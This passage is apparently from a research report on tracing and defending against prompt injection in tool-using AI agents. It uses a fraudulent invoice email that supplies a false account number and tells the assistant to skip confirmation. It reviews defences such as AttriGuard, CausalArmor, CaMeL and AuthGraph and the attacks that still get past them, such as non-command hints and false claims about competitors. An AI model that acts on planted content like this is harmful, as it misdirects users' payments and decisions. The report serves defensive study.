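| Removing email B while C remains | 0.96 and 0.90 | 280 |
| Removing email C while B remains | 0.96 and 0.94 | about 1,860 |

A report that removing an email made no significant difference therefore means little unless it also states the number of runs.

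Sharing random draws can reduce the number of runs needed, because chance then tends to affect both runs in a pair the same way. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 percent fewer samples when they compared different models this way. In the best case for email C, removing it stops the payment in 2 percent of pairs and changes nothing in the rest, and about 380 pairs would be enough. Sharing draws doesn't change the average effect, so she can use it to save runs without claiming anything about what would have happened in the incident itself.

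### Hosted models

Most companies use a model on the provider's servers, where the output can vary even at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this to rounding, which can make a computer's result depend on the order in which it adds numbers. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

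Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of the additions in the model's computation, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

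*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences matter more for models that reason at length, because an early change can lead to a different chain of reasoning. An assistant that writes a note before paying faces the same risk.

An investigator with the weights and a private server can largely solve this problem. *CoRun* (2026) reproduced seeded random sampling exactly for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the server processed the prompts one at a time or together, though the outputs were at most eight tokens long. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 identical runs on one type of graphics processor but small numerical differences between two types, so the investigator may also need the same type of processor as the original run. Ordinary services have been slow to adopt such fixes. *BlockLock* (November 2026) finds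 that serving systems still don't provide reproducibility in practice and that every existing solution has drawbacks.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested one hosted model, none of four repeated calls reproduced the original answer. On a server they controlled, 34 of 34 did. Four calls are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, which it did not guarantee to use. Still, an investigator who depends on a hosted model should expect to make claims only about how often an output occurs.

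Even those claims require the right version of the model, which may not stay available for long. Anthropic told developers on 19 February 2026 that it would retire Claude Haiku 3 on 20 April, according to its *Model deprecations*. The company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, so it might still be able to repeat a test that its customers no longer can. If the investigator can't get the original model run, she has to use a stand-in, and her rates describe the stand-in. If she expects a dispute over the payment, she should finish her runs before the retirement date and keep every output.

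## Influence and authorization

An investigator can correctly identify the item that most influenced an output and still blame the wrong item. When an assistant has to look up Alice's account number before it can pay her, the lookup result gets a very high ablation score even though nothing has gone wrong. The printing supplier's genuine invoice would also get a very high score if it were the only item in the mailbox.

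Ahad and colleagues contrast the payment to Alice with one in which the tool's text leads the agent to pay Mallory. Both payments depend on the tool's text, but the user chose to pay only Alice. An influence score does not show whether the user chose the recipient.

### Information, control and permission

Authorization concerns whether the user or operator permitted an action, and permission can differ for each part of the action. The bookkeeper asked the assistant to pay the printing supplier, which authorizes both the payment and the recipient. The amount may come from the invoice, but nobody authorized an unknown sender to provide the account number.

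A second distinction is between supplying information and exerting control. An item supplies information when it provides a fact that the assistant uses to carry out the task, and it exerts control when it changes what the assistant sets out to do. *AttriGuard* bases its defence on this distinction. According to the paper, the user's request is the main reason for an action in ordinary work, and tool results mostly fill in the details. In an attack, the tool results also supply the reason for the action.

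It is tempting to treat information as harmless and control as an attack, but either can be permitted or not:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The invoice gives the supplier's account number | The stranger's email gives a false account number |
| Control | The bookkeeper says to follow the invoice's payment instructions, and the invoice asks for a reference number | The stranger's email tells assistants to skip confirmation |

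For this reason, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, define prompt injection by authority rather than wording. Under their definition, planted content is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A false statement from a source with that authority is ordinary misinformation. If the real supplier mistyped its own account number, the payment would be misdirected, but there would be no injection.

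### Moving one value from the user to a tool

In most tests of defences, the attack changes the external text, the action and its authorization at once. Ahad and colleagues separated these factors in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user's request contained a value the action needed, such as Alice's account number, and in another, a legitimate tool returned the same value. The user's permission, the exact action and its intended effect stayed fixed. The cases produced 96 conditions, but the researchers treated only the 24 cases as independent.

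They scored each action with CausalArmor's signal, which compares the leave-one-out effect of the user's request with that of the untrusted text. A lower score means the untrusted text matters more, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they reconstructed the signal from its published description. As a check, they ran a full reconstruction of the defence with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. It let 3.4 percent of attacks succeed and completed 51.5 percent of ordinary tasks. Kim and colleagues reported 0.6 and 56.3 percent. The findings therefore apply to the published formula and may not hold exactly for the original software.

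The researchers also scored an unauthorized version of each action, such as the payment to Mallory. Two models served as scorers:

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack when the value moved to the tool | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average shift caused by the move | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Cases in which the unauthorized action looked worse than the authorized one | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
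| Average gap between the unauthorized and authorized actions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless move shifted the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The first two rows follow from how ablation works. When the account number is in the request, a model can't predict it without the request. When the number is in a tool result, removing the request hurts the prediction less and removing the tool result hurts it more. With Llama as the scorer, the user's support fell by 0.43 on average and the tool's rose by 0.75, together accounting for the shift of 1.18. The scores correctly reflected the account number's new location, but under CausalArmor's default rule this changed the verdict from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

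The signal contains information about attacks, since unauthorized actions looked worse on average, but no cutoff separated them well from authorized ones. A cutoff low enough to flag no authorized actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

The researchers constructed these cases and prescribed the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. Different unauthorized actions would probably change the average gap, so the comparison of averages is weaker evidence than the 24 shifts in the same direction. The study doesn't estimate how often such false alarms occur in practice, but a smaller sample of 29 ordinary benchmark decisions showed a similar pattern. The user's request was the main influence in 75 percent of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 17 percent of those where the agent had to look it up.

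### Whether models respect a source's authority

A model could in principle use information from any source while letting only authorized sources settle a decision. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how closely models approach this. They built 450 tasks, each with one correct next action, and specified which sources could settle the choice of tool and which could settle each argument. They then added a statement that either supported the correct choice or competed with it, in two versions that differed only in whether a label marked the statement's source as trusted or untrusted.

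Across five open models, switching a statement's label between trusted and untrusted changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4 percent of cases with a competing statement and 1.7 percent of cases with a supporting one. The gap between these rates ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the changes were improvements. When a competing statement's label went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0 percent of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2 percent from right to wrong.

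The models discounted untrusted statements, but only partly. With a written rule about which sources to trust, they chose wrongly in 6.7 percent of cases with no added statement, 9.5 percent with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2 percent with a trusted one. Without the rule, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9 percent.

An unauthorized item may also have no visible effect until better evidence is missing. In one task, the user's current request was for two checked bags, while an old stored preference was for four. With both in context, Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the current request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. An investigator who deleted only the old preference from the full context would probably have found no effect. This pattern appeared in 2.4 percent of comparisons across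 four models.

All these rates come from tasks designed to contain conflicting evidence, and the label was only a line of text in the prompt. The rates don't show whether a model can keep track of where text really came from over a long session.

### AttriGuard's attempt to remove control

AttriGuard tries to measure control directly. It defines the control effect of the tool results on a proposed call *c* as

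CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

where *p* is the call's probability with the tool results as returned, and *p*₀ is its probability if the same results still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent. If these were 0.90 and 0.30, the control effect would be log 3, or 1.10. By this measure, a lookup of Alice's account number should have almost no control effect, because the number is available in both conditions.

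Nobody can construct the second condition exactly. Removing the cues that led to a particular call would require knowing already which cues those were. This is why AttriGuard treats all tool results alike. A language model rewrites them in up to three ways:

1. Turn structured text that resembles a tool call into plain sentences.
2. Turn direct address into reported speech, so that an order to the reader becomes a description of what the text asks for.
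3. Weaken claims of necessity, so that a payment the text calls essential becomes one that it merely presents as relevant.

The main tests used the first two. In the replay that follows, a proposed call passes automatically if the agent proposes exactly the same call again, and fails if the agent doesn't use that tool. If only the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. The replay keeps the agent's earlier actions and written reasoning, so a tainted note from an earlier step would remain in the context.

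*AttriGuard* reports that no attack succeeded against defended agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3-70B, in 882 AgentDojo cases for each of four attack types. With no attack, the Gemini agent completed 67 percent of tasks with the defence and 58 percent without it, while the Llama agent completed 54 percent with it and 60 percent without it. When the attacker knew the defence and could try up to 200 versions of each attack, 7 percent of attacks succeeded on Gemini and 10 percent on Llama. Between 25 and 82 percent succeeded against the other defences in that test.

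Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacks mentioned, without giving a command, that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as part of its task. The paper also excludes cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine the harmful action, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. It argues that the attribution in such cases is correct but can't establish whether the list is genuine.

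Other researchers got less favourable results. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated AgentSentry, a competing defence, they found that AttriGuard intervened in 26 percent of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, and that 4 percent of attacks against it succeeded on average.

Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard ten times on the authorized and unauthorized versions of each of their 24 cases:

| | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
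|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Went to the second model | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by the second model | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |
| Blocked in total | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The second model blocked a higher share of the unauthorized actions it received than of the authorized ones, but fewer unauthorized actions reached it because the replay had more often produced the identical call. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in total blocking runs from 36 percentage points in one direction to 15 in the other. The data therefore don't establish that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often, but they also provide no evidence that it distinguishes the two kinds overall.

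Outcomes were better when the agent could continue after a block. In 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the context, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorized proposals, the agent then did what the user had authorized. But in all nine runs where AttriGuard blocked an authorized proposal, the user never got the authorized result. AttriGuard can thus reduce harm even though a single block is poor evidence that an action was unauthorized.

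### False facts without instructions

Preventing a model from following injected instructions does not remove false information, which can be enough for an attack. In one of the 90 cases in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a buyer wants a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence can contain a demand ("Issue a refund of $1,074.99") or a false statement ("The authorized refund total is $1,074.99"). Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of text on five models, with and without a defence that detects and removes injected content. The defence cut the success rate of demands from 15.0 to 2.4 percent, but it cut the success rate of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent.

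Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, give an example that contains no instruction. A coding agent has to choose between two software packages, and the publisher of one falsely writes in its description that the other is no longer being developed. In the main test, the agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 cases. Across eight model versions, the false claim's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The user had left the choice to the agent and both packages were permitted options, so a test for extra control finds nothing unusual.

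Labelling each description as the publisher's own claim did not help. The agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim, again in all 72 cases. Louck and colleagues instead propose checking a publisher's standing, meaning its right to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package dead, and software can check who owns a package without determining which claim is true. When this check was used to decide which entries needed intervention, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices.

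The check depends on knowing who the text came from. A package registry records who published each entry, but in the invoice case a stranger is posing as the supplier. A supplier is entitled to announce a change to its own bank, so the company would first have to establish that the email didn't come from the supplier.

### Joining influence to a record of permissions

Influence can still be useful evidence. Ahad and colleagues conclude that a defence should use it but check authority separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also argues for considering both. It describes indirect injection as a way of bypassing authorization, and warns that limiting an agent's authority without modelling untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause.

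For the invoice case, the permission record could be short. The bookkeeper's request can determine the recipient, the invoice can determine the amount, and only the company's register of suppliers can determine the account number. Ablation shows that the stranger's email supplied the account number the assistant used. Both the permission record and the ablation result are needed to support the finding that an unauthorized item determined the account number. The genuine invoice may have had just as much influence, but only over details it was authorized to determine.

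AuthGraph, the system Wang and Li (2026) present in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, automatically compares where the values in an agent's actions came from with what the user authorized. It builds a graph of each. It derives the authorization graph from the user's request alone, before any outside text can affect it, then checks the provenance graph for tools and sources that the authorization graph does not allow.

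The permission record has to be specific. If it requires only that the account number come from the mailbox, the stranger's email satisfies it. AuthGraph has a related limit. According to Louck and colleagues, its designers acknowledge that a poisoned value passes the check if it comes from the expected tool. AgentSentry has a similar gap. After detecting an attack, it requires support for each sensitive argument, but facts that survive its cleaning, such as a false account number, count as support.

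Strict rules can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, the defence CaMeL accepted arguments such as recipients and amounts only from trusted fields. This cut attack success from 17.0 to 1.3 percent, but agents completed only 13 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 95 percent without a defence. The loss depends heavily on the tasks. In AttriGuard's tests on AgentDojo with Gemini, agents completed 38 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 58 percent without a defence.

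People may also disagree about what the permissions are. When three outside annotators labelled a sample of the items in the provenance audit, their agreed labels matched those of Liao and colleagues only 79 percent of the time. An auditor who writes the permission record after an incident may be influenced by knowing how it ended. She would do better to use rules the company wrote before the incident, such as a policy on changes of bank details.

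### Whether path-specific effects could separate information from control

An investigator might hope to use path-specific effects to measure one route for information and another for control. The simplest attempt splits the stranger's email into its false account number and its instruction to use that number without asking. This resembles the separable effects that epidemiologists study by splitting a drug into its ingredients. Suppose that this is the only fraudulent email and that four versions of it give these invented rates:

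| Account number in the email | Instruction | Probability that the assistant pays the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's | Present | 0.90 |
| Stranger's | Absent | 0.60 |
| Genuine | Present | 0.02 |
| Genuine | Absent | 0.02 |

The false number and the instruction together raise the probability by 0.88. If the investigator adds the number first, information accounts for 0.58 of the increase and control for 0.30. If she adds the instruction first, it has no effect because the assistant has no false number to use, so information accounts for the whole 0.88. Control's share is therefore about a third or zero, depending on the order. The first order seems more useful here because it measures what the instruction added once the false number was present, but the investigator has to defend that choice.

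This experiment also separates the effects of two pieces of text, but not two routes by which the same text affects the output. The sentence "Our bank details have changed" states a fact and may also prompt the assistant to act. To separate these roles, she would need a mediator that carries only the text's control over the assistant's actions, such as an internal signal for whether the model is treating the text as an instruction.

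The signal that Yu and colleagues found inside Qwen is a candidate for separating control from information. In one test with six tools, they edited the model's state along the direction that distinguishes instructions from data. The share of calls with malicious arguments fell from 88 to 12 percent, while accuracy on benign arguments fell only from 92.5 to 91.2 percent. These results are consistent with the edit reducing control while preserving information. An auditor would need the same result for cases like Alice's, where the benign value comes from the same text as the attack.

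*CounterSteer* (2026) reports that the internal signature of an injected command was weak or absent when the legitimate context included an instruction to follow the instructions in a document. A control test indicated that the signature tracked whether anyone had granted authority, not merely whether the prompt mentioned instructions. Such a signal might help detect attacks, but it mixes whether the text controls the model with what the model treats as permitted. An attacker may be able to change the latter, since one of the models tested, gpt-oss-20b, became more likely to comply as the injected text claimed more authority.

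A convincing path-specific analysis would therefore need at least four measurements:

1. The signal should change when the same sentence goes from data to instruction, and stay the same when only the facts in it change.
2. Resetting the signal should stop the assistant from obeying the email, while leaving it able to report the account number correctly.
3. The analysis should follow both roles through later steps. A reasoning note may contain both the false number and the decision not to ask for confirmation, so the investigator would need versions of the note with only one of them.
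4. The tests should include permitted control, such as a to-do list the user wants carried out, and unpermitted information, such as the stranger's account number. Without both, a method that merely detects commands could appear to detect violations of permission.
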